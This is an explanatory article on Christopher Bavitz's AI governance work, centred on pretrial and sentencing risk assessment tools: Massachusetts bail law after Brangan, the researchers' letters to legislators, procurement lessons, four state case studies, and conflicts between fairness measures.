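# Chris Bavitz on AI governance, law and algorithmic risk assessment

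## Who is Chris Bavitz, and what has he worked on?

Christopher T. Bavitz is a lawyer and clinical professor at Harvard Law School who works on intellectual property, media law and the governance of artificial intelligence. Most of his AI policy work concerns how governments choose and use algorithms, especially the statistical tools that score criminal defendants for risk. He did nearly all of this work with colleagues at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), from 2017 onwards.

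According to *Christopher Bavitz*, his official Harvard Law School biography, Bavitz earned a degree in international relations from Tufts University and a law degree from the University of Michigan in 1998. He then spent four years as a litigation associate at the law firms Sonnenschein Nath & Rosenthal and RubinBaum, working mostly on copyright and trademark matters. He later became senior director of legal affairs at the record company EMI Music North America. In 2008 he moved to Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, where law students work for real clients on technology matters, from litigation to business deals. The clinic dates from 1999 and is part of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a Harvard research center.

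The Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Christopher Bavitz*, lists his later appointments and his projects by date. He became the clinic's managing director in 2013, a clinical professor in 2014 and the law school's vice dean for experiential and clinical education in 2021, with responsibility for supporting 36 clinics and 11 student practice organizations. He is also a faculty co-director of the Center. He still practices mainly in music, entertainment and technology law. His research at the Center includes AI governance and when online platforms must take content down.

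### The Harvard–MIT initiative

The AI work started with a grant program. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), a group of donors announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund on January 10, 2017, to apply the humanities and social sciences to AI. Harvard Law School's announcement lists the donors as the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Jim Pallotta, founder of the Raptor Group. The donors chose the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, an interdisciplinary technology laboratory, as the fund's academic anchors.

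The Fund's first round of grants came to $7.6 million. The two anchor institutions received $5.9 million of this for work on media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*. The wider program took the name Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Its website, *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, calls it a "hybrid research effort and philanthropic fund" because it both did research and funded other people's.

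The Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab ran the Initiative jointly, with different emphases. In *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative*, the Center describes its role as strategic and advisory, alongside its own research, some of which concerns governments as both buyers and regulators of automated systems. Its work on the justice system focused more on law and public administration. At the Media Lab, a team named Humanizing AI in Law looked for uses of the technology other than the usual one of predicting who will offend.

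Bavitz's exact role in this work is not entirely clear. The Center lists Algorithms and Justice, the Initiative's strand on government use of algorithms, among his projects, and he wrote about it in 2017 as "our work". Neither Harvard biography describes him as leading or co-leading the Initiative. He signed two open letters to Massachusetts legislators and was the first-named author of a 2018 report on four states. He also co-wrote, with nine others, a paper on when AI systems should explain their decisions, but he was not a lead author.

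### Risk assessment tools and the law of bail

A risk assessment tool uses statistics to score how likely a defendant is to miss court or to be arrested or convicted again. It bases the score on what happened with earlier defendants who had similar records, using facts such as age and prior convictions. The score therefore describes a group and cannot identify which of its members will go on to offend.

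In *Assessing the Assessments*, the four-state report, Bavitz, Bookman and colleagues (2018) describe two main uses of risk assessment tools in court. Judges use them at the pretrial stage, when deciding on release, bail or detention, and at sentencing. Corrections departments also use risk scores, according to *What Is Risk Assessment*, a guide from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance. Many reformers like the tools because they offer an alternative to money bail, under which a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. But Bavitz and colleagues cite evidence that some tools amplify racial bias, and they warn that judges and lawyers cannot interpret the results of others. In *Efficiency vs. Equity*, a review of the field, Atkinson and Casagrande (2026) still describe a growing discussion about AI in these assessments.

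Criminal justice became the main case study because the Fund had paid for work on it, courts were already using the tools, and the stakes were as high as any in government, since a judge's decision can take away someone's liberty. There was also a body of law to check a tool against, which Bavitz did in a blog post he signed alone.

In *MA SJC Ruling on Bail Instructive Re*, Bavitz (2017) drew out what *Brangan v. Commonwealth*, a case that did not involve an algorithm, would require of one. Jahmal Brangan had been in a Massachusetts jail since January 2014, after his arrest for armed robbery, because he could not pay bail set at various times between $20,000 and $50,000 in cash. He argued that the judge had ignored his finances and so violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away liberty or property. In August 2017 the Supreme Judicial Court,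 the state's highest court, ordered a new bail decision.

The court allowed a judge to set bail that a defendant cannot afford, but only where nothing less would bring the person back for trial. The judge had to consider the defendant's means, explain how the amount was reached, and say why no milder condition would do. The court also distinguished flight risk from dangerousness, which the prosecution had conflated. Under the state's bail statute, a judge may consider flight risk when setting the amount, but may consider dangerousness only when setting other conditions of release.

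Bavitz thought that distinction was the most useful part of the ruling for anyone designing a tool. A judge has to know which question a tool helps to answer, what data it uses, and at which stage of the legal analysis its answer is relevant or forbidden. A tool that gives one combined score for the risk of missing court and the risk of being arrested again might be quite accurate but still be wrong for setting the amount of bail in Massachusetts, because the score mixes a permitted consideration with a prohibited one.

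He found a second difficulty in how the lower court handled Brangan's proposal of release on $5,000 cash with a GPS tracking bracelet, which the judge had rejected without giving reasons. Bavitz read the ruling as requiring courts to compare the options before them, but a bare risk score does not show how far a bracelet would reduce the risk. General patterns also cannot establish what a particular defendant can afford. Bail is therefore a poor fit for a tool that returns a single number, even though it looks easy to automate because it involves weighing a list of factors and reaching a decision.

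Bavitz argued that if courts use algorithms in bail hearings, the designers must satisfy the constitution as well as the state statute, and that the reasons judges must give under *Brangan* could guide the audit of a tool. He did not argue for keeping algorithms out of these hearings.

### Government adoption in four steps

In July 2018 the project team published *Algorithms and Justice*, a Berkman Klein Center retrospective on the team's first year. The essay places this concern with judges within a larger account of how governments come to use algorithms. The center lists it on the pages of both Bavitz and Kira Hessekiel, a co-author of the four-state report. The essay presents the team's views and does not identify any as Bavitz's own.

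The team describes adoption in four steps. A developer, often a private company, builds a tool. A government office chooses it and buys or licenses it. Officials use it in their work. Its use then affects the people of that city or state. The team found something missing at each step: data on how developers had built their tools, guidance for the officers who bought them, rules for how officials should interact with them, and rigorous long-term study of the results.

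Different law applies as a tool moves along this path. Development and procurement raise questions of government contracting, including what a public office may demand of a private supplier. Use raises questions of due process, since a defendant whose liberty is at stake can ask how the court reached its decision. Impact raises questions of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unequal treatment by the state, which require looking at how decisions affect legally protected groups. A tool can meet one of these legal requirements and fail another. For instance, a judge might explain a decision fully to the defendant, while the tool's effects across the county fall more heavily on one race.

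The team emphasized procurement most because many of the opportunities to change a tool, or the way a government introduces it, depend on agreements that officials sign before anyone uses it. During procurement, a government can also specify what it wants the tool to achieve and how it will measure success. The team had found that some of the main concerns came from programs with poorly defined goals and vague evaluation plans, which better software would not fix.

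One proposal was to set technical standards for transparency, bias and explainability, then bar governments from buying products that fell short. Someone would first have to audit and certify the products against those standards. The team thought this might be especially hard for AI because the systems are complex and opaque, and it offered no ready model for doing it. The team reported some success in talking to officials. State attorneys general and their staff worked through hypothetical AI cases at a forum in spring 2018, and the team came away convinced that policymakers could understand the issues if given the chance to learn.

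The team credited computer scientists with asking a harder question early: "for what are we optimizing?" An algorithm needs a target. In bail, the target might be getting people back to court or preventing new crimes, and each conflicts with the interest in keeping unconvicted people out of jail. Choosing a target for sentencing is even harder, because lawyers disagree about what punishment is for.

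The team acknowledged that its four-step account does not answer this. It called its approach "very descriptive" because it mostly followed existing procedures and suggested small changes to them. Some Media Lab colleagues wanted to go further. In *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar, Joichi Ito, Madars Virza and Jonathan Zittrain argued that the debate over risk assessment was fundamentally about purpose, more than about bias or accuracy. The Media Lab work covered causes as well as correlations, and uses of technology beyond deciding whom to lock up. This poses a difficulty for advice about procurement, because an office could specify its goals, test its tool and publish everything, and still have bought a tool that serves the wrong purpose.

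### The risk assessment tool database

The team set out to build a public database of risk assessment tools, because people needed to know which tools existed before they could compare them. It would gather the available information for officials, researchers and activists, including how each tool worked, where courts used it, and the relevant case law and regulation. Team members spent months designing the entries with researchers and advocates. By July 2018 they were collecting data and expected to launch the database at the end of that summer.

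In most cases, the database could not offer the tools themselves, because the team was collecting publicly available information and the inner workings of many tools were not public. This seriously limits such a resource, since a reader might learn which factors a tool considers but could not run test cases through it to see how the score changes. The team hoped that outside attention would push companies and governments towards disclosure.

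Researchers also lacked data to test existing or new tools. State and local governments held much of it, often in forms outsiders could not easily access, and some of it did not exist in usable form. The team considered data-sharing agreements with governments, data from private holders, and courtroom observation with the help of defense lawyers. Each option raised privacy questions that the team had not yet resolved.

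It is unclear whether the database opened on schedule or still works. The Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithms and Justice* project page describes it as a database the Center is developing, but the page is undated and may be old. A separate project did produce a similar database, which *Interview Results* describes as covering more than 300 jurisdictions and the pretrial tools they use. Its entries include the factors each tool weighs and whether the tool gives combined or separate risk scores, which is the information a judge would need after *Brangan*.

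### Generative AI and copyright

Despite his background in music law, Bavitz appears to have made few public statements about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. The fullest is a "Last Lecture" he gave to graduating law students in April 2024, which Harvard Law Today reported in *With an AI assist, Bavitz urges students to look beyond the binary* (2024).

He had tried to write the lecture with a chatbot. General requests produced platitudes about work-life balance. When he supplied the texts of earlier Last Lectures, the system identified their themes competently, but he felt that the "heart and soul" had gone. He conceded that a human summarizer might have lost it too. He was less interested in whether people or machines do things better than in "what better means", a line the Berkman Klein Center (2024) also used in its notice of the talk.

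Bavitz discussed "fake Drake", a viral song that purported to feature Drake and The Weeknd but included neither. He said the song had started useful conversations about authenticity and the state-law right of publicity, but he worried that sorting music into real and fake was too simple. Artists had reworked other people's recordings long before AI, and he pointed to the reggae producer Lee "Scratch" Perry, who used studio effects to make new versions of existing records. He also mentioned Holly Herndon, who creates AI versions of her own voice and invites other musicians to use them. He expected AI to change legal research much as the databases Lexis and Westlaw had, and he was "moderately optimistic" that graduates would cope.

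In those reported remarks, Bavitz does not address whether a company may train a model on copyrighted work without permission. The Cyberlaw Clinic, which he manages, says it has advised clients on the use of creative works to train machines and on the intellectual property status of machine-generated works. In 2024 it also helped the Public Interest Patent Law Institute file comments with the US patent office stressing human inventorship, and helped the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman with a comment on AI to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Those filings present the clients' positions, so they are weak evidence of Bavitz's own views.

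## What did he and his colleagues ask Massachusetts lawmakers to do?

On October 27, 2017, two months after the *Brangan* ruling, the Massachusetts Senate passed Senate Bill 2185, *An Act relative to criminal justice reform* (2017), which would have brought a risk assessment tool into the state's bail hearings. The bill was a long package of changes to criminal law, and very little of it concerned the tool. One sentence required the state's pretrial services to "create or choose" a tool to help judges decide on release or detention, if the legislature provided the money. Another required testing in Massachusetts to find and eliminate unintended bias. Senators also adopted an amendment that made the tool's risk factors, data and audit results public records, which defense lawyers could demand before trial.

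Eleven Harvard and MIT researchers wrote to the legislature on November 9, while the House was still considering its own reforms. In *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues (2017) accepted that risk assessment tools "may have a place" in criminal justice and might sometimes improve on existing practice, but objected that the Senate had treated a complicated subject cursorily. They asked the state to study the subject, ideally before requiring a tool and at the latest before building or buying one. The signers included Zittrain, Ito and the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Ronald Rivest, and all signed as individuals.

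### The five requests

In the letter, Bavitz and his colleagues asked the state to define fairness before it adopted a tool, because no tool can avoid trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. They also asked for rules on proxy variables. California had adopted tools early, and its counties used different ones. By 2017 its legislators were considering a bill to remove housing and employment status from these tools, as strong proxies for race and class. The bill would have forced counties to change tools already in use. The researchers thought Massachusetts could avoid this by settling these questions first.

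Their second request was that each jurisdiction validate the tool by comparing its predictions with later events, such as missed court dates and new convictions, and checking whether its errors affected one race or gender more than another. Outside researchers would need the data and the algorithm to run such tests properly. An independent group, possibly a standing commission of statisticians, criminologists and pretrial and probation workers, would review the results regularly.

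The researchers also wanted records that auditors could use, training for everyone who handled the scores, and a common framework for acting on a score. That framework would draw on research into which conditions of release, such as electronic monitoring or weekly meetings, lower which risks. They asked for a new pretrial agency, separate from probation and corrections, to supervise the additional people judges released.

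The fourth request was that a tool report different risks separately, which matched the lesson Bavitz had drawn from *Brangan*. According to the letter, most pretrial tools did not do this well enough. A defendant who is likely to miss court because of mental illness poses a different problem from one who is likely to commit a violent crime, and a judge has to tell them apart to choose suitable conditions for each. The last request was that the state consider building its own tool and, if it bought one instead, set strict terms for the vendor.

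### Why "high risk" is a policy choice

The letter said that sorting defendants into high, medium and low risk "is a matter of policy, not math". Statistics can estimate how often people with a given score missed court or were arrested. But someone still has to choose the cut-offs, which means deciding how many people who would have stayed out of trouble the state is willing to jail to prevent one crime. If officials lower the cut-off for "high risk", more defendants get that label although nothing about them has changed.

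For example, a different group (Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues, 2019) later looked at the data behind the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*. Of the people the tool flagged for violence, 8% were arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial, compared with 2% of those it did not flag. Flagged defendants were therefore about four times as likely to face such an arrest, but it was still very unlikely. More data would not answer whether an 8% chance justifies detention, because that is a question about liberty and public safety.

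The label matters because people react to it. The 2017 letter warned that judges, prosecutors and defendants might give too much weight to a number from a computer. The 2019 statement cites an experiment on decisions about sexually violent offenders, in which participants predicted that people labeled "moderate-high" or "high" would reoffend at more than twice the true rate. The Senate's clause called for a "risk assessment classification" without specifying who would set the boundaries between classes, so an agency or a vendor could easily have ended up setting them.

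### The voting machine comparison

The researchers drew their advice on procurement from the history of electronic voting. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, many local governments bought new voting machines. Nearly twenty years later, according to the letter, many of those governments were stuck in contracts they regretted with a handful of vendors whose machines were unreliable. Some vendors asserted intellectual property rights in ways that made the machines harder to audit. Unhappy officials rarely switched, because they had already spent the money and built their procedures around the equipment.

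A court system could get stuck in the same way. Once it has trained its staff on one company's score and organized its hearings and records around that score, dropping the tool becomes expensive even if it performs badly. If the method is secret, officials may not even find out that it does. In their letter, Bavitz and his colleagues therefore saw strong arguments for developing tools publicly and sharing results between jurisdictions. If Massachusetts bought a tool anyway, they wrote, it should consider more than cost and efficiency, and use its purchasing power to demand access. They cited a New York City bill as a possible model. It would have made agencies publish their source code and let the public run their own test data through the algorithms.

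The comparison is strongest for proprietary tools. The Public Safety Assessment's scoring rules are available online, as Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) point out in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, a defense of risk assessment tools. A court that used the assessment would face less secrecy, but it would still have to retrain staff and change procedures to stop using it.

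### From conditions to opposition

By February 2018 both chambers had passed reform bills with provisions on risk assessment, and a conference committee was reconciling them, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators re* (2018). The group wrote again, this time with ten signatories. Dwork and Rivest did not sign, and Mason Kortz of the clinic joined.

The first letter had mostly described how to adopt a tool well. In the second, *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, the researchers opposed requiring one, writing that the right approach was "not a mandate in favor of adoption". They argued that the technology was changing very fast and that knowledge of its effects was still at an early stage. They also warned that the effects could reach far into a justice system whose parts interact in complicated ways, and that institutional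 inertia might make a tool hard to abandon. This last concern extends the voting machine argument, because it applies to public tools too. The researchers wanted the state to spend time on study, transparent processes and best practices, but did not ask for a ban.

### What Massachusetts did

The final law, *An Act Relative to Criminal Justice Reform*, passed in 2018 and contained no pretrial tool. It created a pretrial services initiative whose main duties were to develop programs that reduce unnecessary detention and to remind defendants of their court dates. It also added much of *Brangan* to the bail statute, including the judge's duty to give reasons for unaffordable bail.

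This was close to what the second letter had asked for, although it is unclear how much the letter influenced the committee. However, the legislature placed pretrial services inside the probation office, while the researchers had wanted an independent agency.

The law also set up a commission on bail reform and required it to evaluate, among other things, whether risk factors should help determine who gets bail. The commission decided against recommending risk assessment tools because they carried a high risk of racial bias, as WGBH reported in *State commission recommends keeping cash bail in Massachusetts at least for now* (2020). It also thought it was too early to abolish cash bail. An analysis of 300,000 cases had found that district court judges ordered 6.9% of defendants held on bail after *Brangan*, down only slightly from 7.8% before the ruling.

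Ohio's new bail rule of July 2020 also did not require a risk assessment tool, again because of concerns about bias, but it let judges adopt one locally, according to the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial and Risk Assessment Tool List*.

Massachusetts has kept this arrangement. As of 2026, the pretrial services statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, lists the same two duties and no tool. But prisons, parole and probation do use "risk and needs" tools to score people at later stages and plan their supervision and treatment, according to the *Cross-Tracking System*, a public dashboard from the Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security. The 2018 law made the dashboard possible by requiring agencies to report their scores. The office says people on pretrial status are among those who may have no score.

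### The 2019 testimony

Bavitz returned to the legislature on October 1, 2019, this time to speak about government algorithms in general. He supported two bills to create a study commission: *An Act establishing a commission on automated decision-making* (2019), or H.2701, and a Senate companion, S.1876. The House version covered any automated system used by the state that "may affect human welfare", including people's legal rights.

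Bavitz told lawmakers that such a commission was a necessary step towards protecting due process, according to his *MA Legislature Considers Proposals to Study Use of Algorithms in Government* (2019), the Cyberlaw Clinic's account of the hearing. Thirteen others from the Berkman Klein community joined his written submission as individuals. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts gave the more immediate reason that public bodies in the state, including the juvenile probation system and the Disabled Persons Protection Commission, already used risk assessment tools without regulation, and that people who did not know a tool had scored them could not challenge it.

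Bavitz also warned that trade secret and intellectual property claims, which the bills listed among the topics for the commission to examine, "may impact (or impede)" the commission's own work. A company that refuses to tell a defendant how its tool works, as happened in Eric Loomis's case in Wisconsin, might also refuse to tell the commission. The commission would then know least about the most secretive tools, which most need outside study.

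The bills never got far enough to test this. A joint committee approved H.2701 in December 2019, and it reached the House Ways and Means Committee the following May. The legislature's record for January 5, 2021 reads "No further action taken". A Senate version reached the Senate Ways and Means Committee in July 2022, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. In the next session a committee endorsed another bill for a commission (2023), which the legislature's page also lists with House Ways and Means. In August 2026 state representative Erika Uyterhoeven filed a much broader proposal, *An Act establishing the Massachusetts Digital Commonwealth* (2026), whose opening findings mention the use of AI in decisions about housing, jobs and healthcare.

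This history shows a limit to the advice to study first. For bail, the advice slowed adoption because Massachusetts had no pretrial tool and could wait. Where agencies already use tools, those tools stay in use until a study is done, and lawmakers failed to pass the proposed study in session after session.

### Should courts use these tools at all?

Five of Bavitz's co-signers, all of whom had signed both letters, took a harder line in *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), arguing that courts should stop using machine learning to predict individual crime. A prediction model finds facts that tend to accompany reoffending without showing what causes it, so it may give a judge a reason to keep someone in jail but little idea of what would help. Jail can also make later crime more likely by weakening family ties and job prospects. A tool that leads to more detention may therefore help create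 the records that later produce high scores.

They proposed using data to find out what causes crime and which interventions reduce it. At a bail hearing, the judge would then ask which form of support or supervision makes a particular problem less likely. This fits the first letter's request for evidence about conditions of release, but it is harder than prediction because court records show only what happened under the conditions a judge chose.

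The 2019 statement rejected pretrial tools outright. Twenty-seven researchers signed it, according to the Berkman Klein Center, and they sent it to officials in several states. Many of its complaints also appear in the 2017 letter, including combined scores, misleading labels and biased data. But the letter treated these as problems for the state to solve before adoption, while the statement said they "cannot be resolved" and recommended other reforms.

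The statement's main reason was that the data is distorted. Police records show arrests, which don't reliably show who committed crimes. The statement cites research in which Black people were 83% more likely than white people to be arrested for marijuana at age 22, and 235% more likely at 27, despite similar rates of use. Prosecutors and courts add disparities through charges, convictions and sentences. A developer can adjust the final scores, but that doesn't correct the records. The definition of danger can make this worse. One Colorado tool counted any new criminal filing, even one from a traffic stop, as a risk to public safety.

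Another of the statement's arguments is weaker. According to the statement, current tools cannot distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's because the uncertainty ranges around the estimates are so wide that nearly everyone's overlap. That may be true of individuals, but the statement's own figures of 8% and 2% show that the Public Safety Assessment did separate a higher-risk group from a lower-risk one.

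Barabas, Dinakar, Ito and Zittrain, who had all signed the 2017 letter, also signed the statement. Bavitz probably did not. His name is not among the 18 on the copy that went to Illinois on June 30, 2019. The center's notice of the final version names two of its directors as signers, Zittrain and the law professor Martha Minow, but not Bavitz.

In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, 119 organizations called for ending money bail and releasing most defendants without using risk assessment tools. The signers include the Massachusetts Bail Fund and the Media Lab's Humanizing AI in Law group, but neither the Berkman Klein Center nor the Cyberlaw Clinic. Like the 2017 letter, *Pretrial Risk Assessments* treats the cut-off for detention as a political choice. The letter asked Massachusetts to set clear goals but left the goals to the state, while the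 groups also said what the choice should be. Where courts insist on using a tool, they said, it should never recommend detention, and courts should suspend it unless an independent audit finds that it has reduced the number of people in jail.

In reply to the 2019 statement, Desmarais and colleagues argued that critics were comparing the tools with an ideal. Without a tool, a judge still sees the defendant's criminal record and race, and often sets bail within minutes with little input from a defense lawyer. They said that most pretrial tools publish their scoring methods and do not rely on arrest records, and that the Public Safety Assessment separates flight risk from danger. They considered the tools useful for ranking defendants by relative risk and saw no evidence that the tools made racial disparities worse, so they concluded that researchers should improve them.

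This answers the complaint about secrecy better than the one about data. The Public Safety Assessment uses prior convictions, and according to the statement, bias affects convictions too. Desmarais and colleagues also acknowledged that most validation studies still measure new crime by new arrests. But they were right that the alternative to a tool can also be unfair, and Massachusetts is an example. After the state's 2017 bail reforms, the share of white people in pretrial detention fell by 40%, while the share of Black people fell by only 3.1%, according to a Harvard Kennedy School report that Shang (2025) summarizes in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*. *On bail policy, Massachusetts must catch up* (2025), an opinion article in CommonWealth Beacon, calls the evidence "suggestive", and that evidence cannot show whether a risk assessment tool would have narrowed or widened the gap.

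## What should a government ask before it adopts a risk assessment tool?

In *Assessing the Assessments*, published on December 14, 2018, Bavitz and four co-authors neither endorse nor reject risk assessment tools on philosophical grounds. They wrote for the officials who have to buy the tools. Legislators usually decide that a state will have a tool, but choosing one often falls to purchasing staff who handle "everything from stationery to uniforms" and may know little about statistics. The report covers sentencing as well as bail and begins with four states that adopted tools early or tried to.

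### Four states

In 2011 Kentucky's legislature required courts to release defendants who posed a low risk of flight or danger, and the state adopted a tool to identify them. The law professor Megan Stevenson later found that black and white defendants within each county benefited about equally. Across the state, however, release rates rose more for white defendants, because judges in counties with mostly white defendants were more likely to relax their bail practices. Nobody could have found this problem by inspecting the tool. Atkinson and Casagrande describe the overall effect as a slight fall in detention, with slight rises in missed court dates and pretrial crime.

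Kentucky responded by taking some decisions away from judges. From 2017 it required release without money bail for people who faced low-level charges and scored as low or moderate risk. The state still uses a tool, now the Public Safety Assessment. According to slides from the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026), staff apply the score and the state supreme court's orders to decide who qualifies for release without seeing a judge. Judges decide the other cases and can use the score as an aid.

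Kentucky counties have varied widely in how often defendants go free without money conditions, from 5% of cases in one county to 68% in another, according to older court data in KyPolicy's *Disparate Justice*. A bill drafted for the 2026 session by the Kentucky General Assembly (2025) would write a validated tool into the bail statute. The courts are also reorganizing pretrial services to fit a new budget, according to Glasgow News 1's *Kentucky Judicial Branch reshapes specialty, juvenile and pretrial services after HB 504* (2026). Bavitz and colleagues had praised the pretrial services office for tracking the effects of the state's 2011 law and adapting to them.

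Wisconsin judges and court officials started using risk assessment tools at sentencing in 2006, hoping to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. Eight counties took part, and each chose its own tool. La Crosse County picked COMPAS, a privately owned tool whose scoring method is a trade secret. Its developer intended it for corrections staff managing cases, and for ten years no rule limited its use in sentencing.

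The limits came from an appeal by Eric Loomis. A La Crosse County court had used COMPAS in deciding to sentence him to six years in prison for his part in a drive-by shooting. Neither he nor the court could examine the tool's method. He argued that using it violated due process because it judged him by the characteristics of groups, including his gender.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claim because the score had not been the only basis for the sentence. But it barred judges from using COMPAS to set a prison term, and required a five-part written warning in reports that contain its scores. The warning tells judges that:

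- the company has kept the method secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and cannot identify a high-risk individual;
- some studies question how the tool classifies minority offenders;
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- the developer did not build it for sentencing.

Bavitz and colleagues concluded that a state should set such limits before courts use a tool. They also cite an expert who praised the ruling but doubted that trial judges would follow it. The warning's weakness is that it gives judges reasons to distrust a score but no guidance on how far to discount it. Wisconsin has since provided some of the best evidence on pretrial tools, because Dane County let Harvard's A2J Lab run a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment.

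By 2017, California's counties were using nearly a dozen different pretrial tools. A group commissioned by the state's supreme court recommended replacing money bail with a validated tool whose factors and algorithm were public. In Santa Cruz County in 2015, judges agreed with 84% of their tool's recommendations to detain but only 47% of its recommendations to release. Judges who use a tool this way may detain many more people than it recommends, and a good tool would not have fixed that. The legislature passed a law in August 2018 to replace money bail with risk assessment, but voters overturned it in a referendum in November 2020.

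A 2010 Pennsylvania law required the state's sentencing commission to develop its own risk assessment tool to help judges choose sentences and reduce incarceration. Critics objected that the tool relied on facts a person could not change, such as age, gender and prior convictions, including juvenile ones, and gave no credit for rehabilitation. They also expected it to count against black defendants, who were more likely to have prior convictions. The commission had studied the tool's racial impact and switched from arrest data to conviction data, but some community groups that testified did not know about the switch. Few people had attended the early public hearings, but opposition later delayed a vote planned for June 2018. The commission adopted a revised tool in September 2019.

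### How accurate is the tool?

Bavitz and colleagues turned these experiences into four questions, about accuracy, fairness, interpretability and ease of use. They say a tool should predict at least as accurately as the alternatives, such as structured judgments by experts. The usual measure of accuracy is the "area under the curve", which is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1.

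The report gives a range of 0.65 to 0.75 for some of the most widely used tools. A tool at 0.7 ranks two people with different outcomes in the wrong order about three times in ten. The figures have hardly changed since. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the evidence, cites 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools.

This measure covers only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool could rank people well and still overstate everyone's risk, so a judge deciding whether to jail someone also needs to know whether the predicted risks are accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies check whether, say, about 10% of people with a predicted 10% risk go on to reoffend.

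Bavitz and colleagues repeat the 2017 letter's call for independent validation in each place that uses a tool. They note that California's corrections department concluded that COMPAS lacked predictive accuracy there, even if it worked elsewhere. New Mexico's courts have obtained such a validation study, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), which tested the Public Safety Assessment across the state's judicial districts.

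### Why fairness tests conflict

A government needs to ask a more exact question than "is it fair?", as the argument over COMPAS shows. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica studied the tool's scores in Florida and found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled 42% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 22% of white defendants. These percentages are false positive rates. Yet a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

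Both findings can be true because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have reoffending rates of 50% and 40%. In each group, the tool labels 65% of the reoffenders "high risk", and 60% of the people it labels "high risk" reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders labeled high risk (65%) | 325 | 260 |
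| Everyone labeled high risk | about 542 | about 433 |
| Wrongly labeled high risk | about 217 | about 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | about 43% | about 29% |

The tool performs identically by two reasonable standards, but an innocent person in Group A is much more likely to get the wrong label. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general formula in 2017:

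false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the group's reoffending rate, v is the share of people labeled "high risk" who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders labeled "high risk". If v and c are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives or labels no reoffenders "high risk".

An official could insist on equal false positive rates, but would have to give up something else. To lower Group A's rate to 29% while still catching 325 reoffenders, the tool could wrongly label only about 144 people in that group "high risk". The label would then be right 69% of the time in Group A and 60% of the time in Group B, so a judge could no longer read it the same way for everyone.

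The reoffending rate, p, includes only recorded reoffending, so unequal policing can account for part of the difference between groups. Better data might narrow that difference, but the conflict would remain as long as the rates differed.

Bavitz and colleagues therefore repeat the 2017 letter's advice that governments define fairness themselves. They also raise the case of a tool that leaves racial bias unchanged but reduces the overall number of people denied bail, and they think the public should debate whether that counts as an improvement.

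Later research has not settled how biased the tools are, partly because so much of it uses the same data. Atkinson and Casagrande found that 36 of the 56 studies they reviewed used the Florida COMPAS data, now more than a decade old, as evidence for or against bias. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), a reanalysis of that data, detected no racial disparity in reoffending within risk groups over short follow-up periods. This supports the claim that the scores mean about the same thing for each race, but it does not address the complaint about false positives.

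Results for the same tool also vary by place. NAPSA (2024), an association of pretrial agencies, lists a 2020 study of the Public Safety Assessment in Kentucky that found no racial bias and a 2021 study in San Francisco that did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that validation studies mostly test whether scores are equally predictive across groups, so a study may find no bias without testing whether the tool wrongly flags people in one group more often than in another.

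### Can people understand and use it?

Interpretability matters to defendants because it helps them contest their scores. The tool may have used a wrong police record or a misunderstood interview answer, and a defendant can correct such an error only by knowing what went into the score. The defendant may also want to challenge the tool's reliability or explain why the score is wrong in this case. For example, it might reflect a past drug problem that the person has overcome.

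Judges need to know which risk a score measures, a point Bavitz had made after *Brangan*, and what period it covers. A five-year prediction of reoffending is of limited use at a bail hearing, where the question is what will happen before trial. Judges should also know whether the score includes problems that treatment could reduce. In 2017, Bavitz and other colleagues had taken up the larger question of what counts as an adequate explanation.

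Finally, a government should ask whether staff can run the tool reliably. Some tools require answers to hundreds of questions, which creates many chances for error. Wording also matters, because the same person may answer "are you using drugs at the moment?" and "do you use drugs?" differently. Agencies may also need translations, records from several offices, and money for licenses and training.

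Present evidence suggests that a government gives up little accuracy by choosing a tool that people can understand. Bavitz and colleagues thought a complex tool with many inputs might predict better than a simple one, but be harder to explain and run. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods, perhaps because courts have only a few simple facts to give it. According to Atkinson and Casagrande, deep learning has shown no additional predictive power in this area, and none of the studies they reviewed reported its use in courtroom risk assessment.

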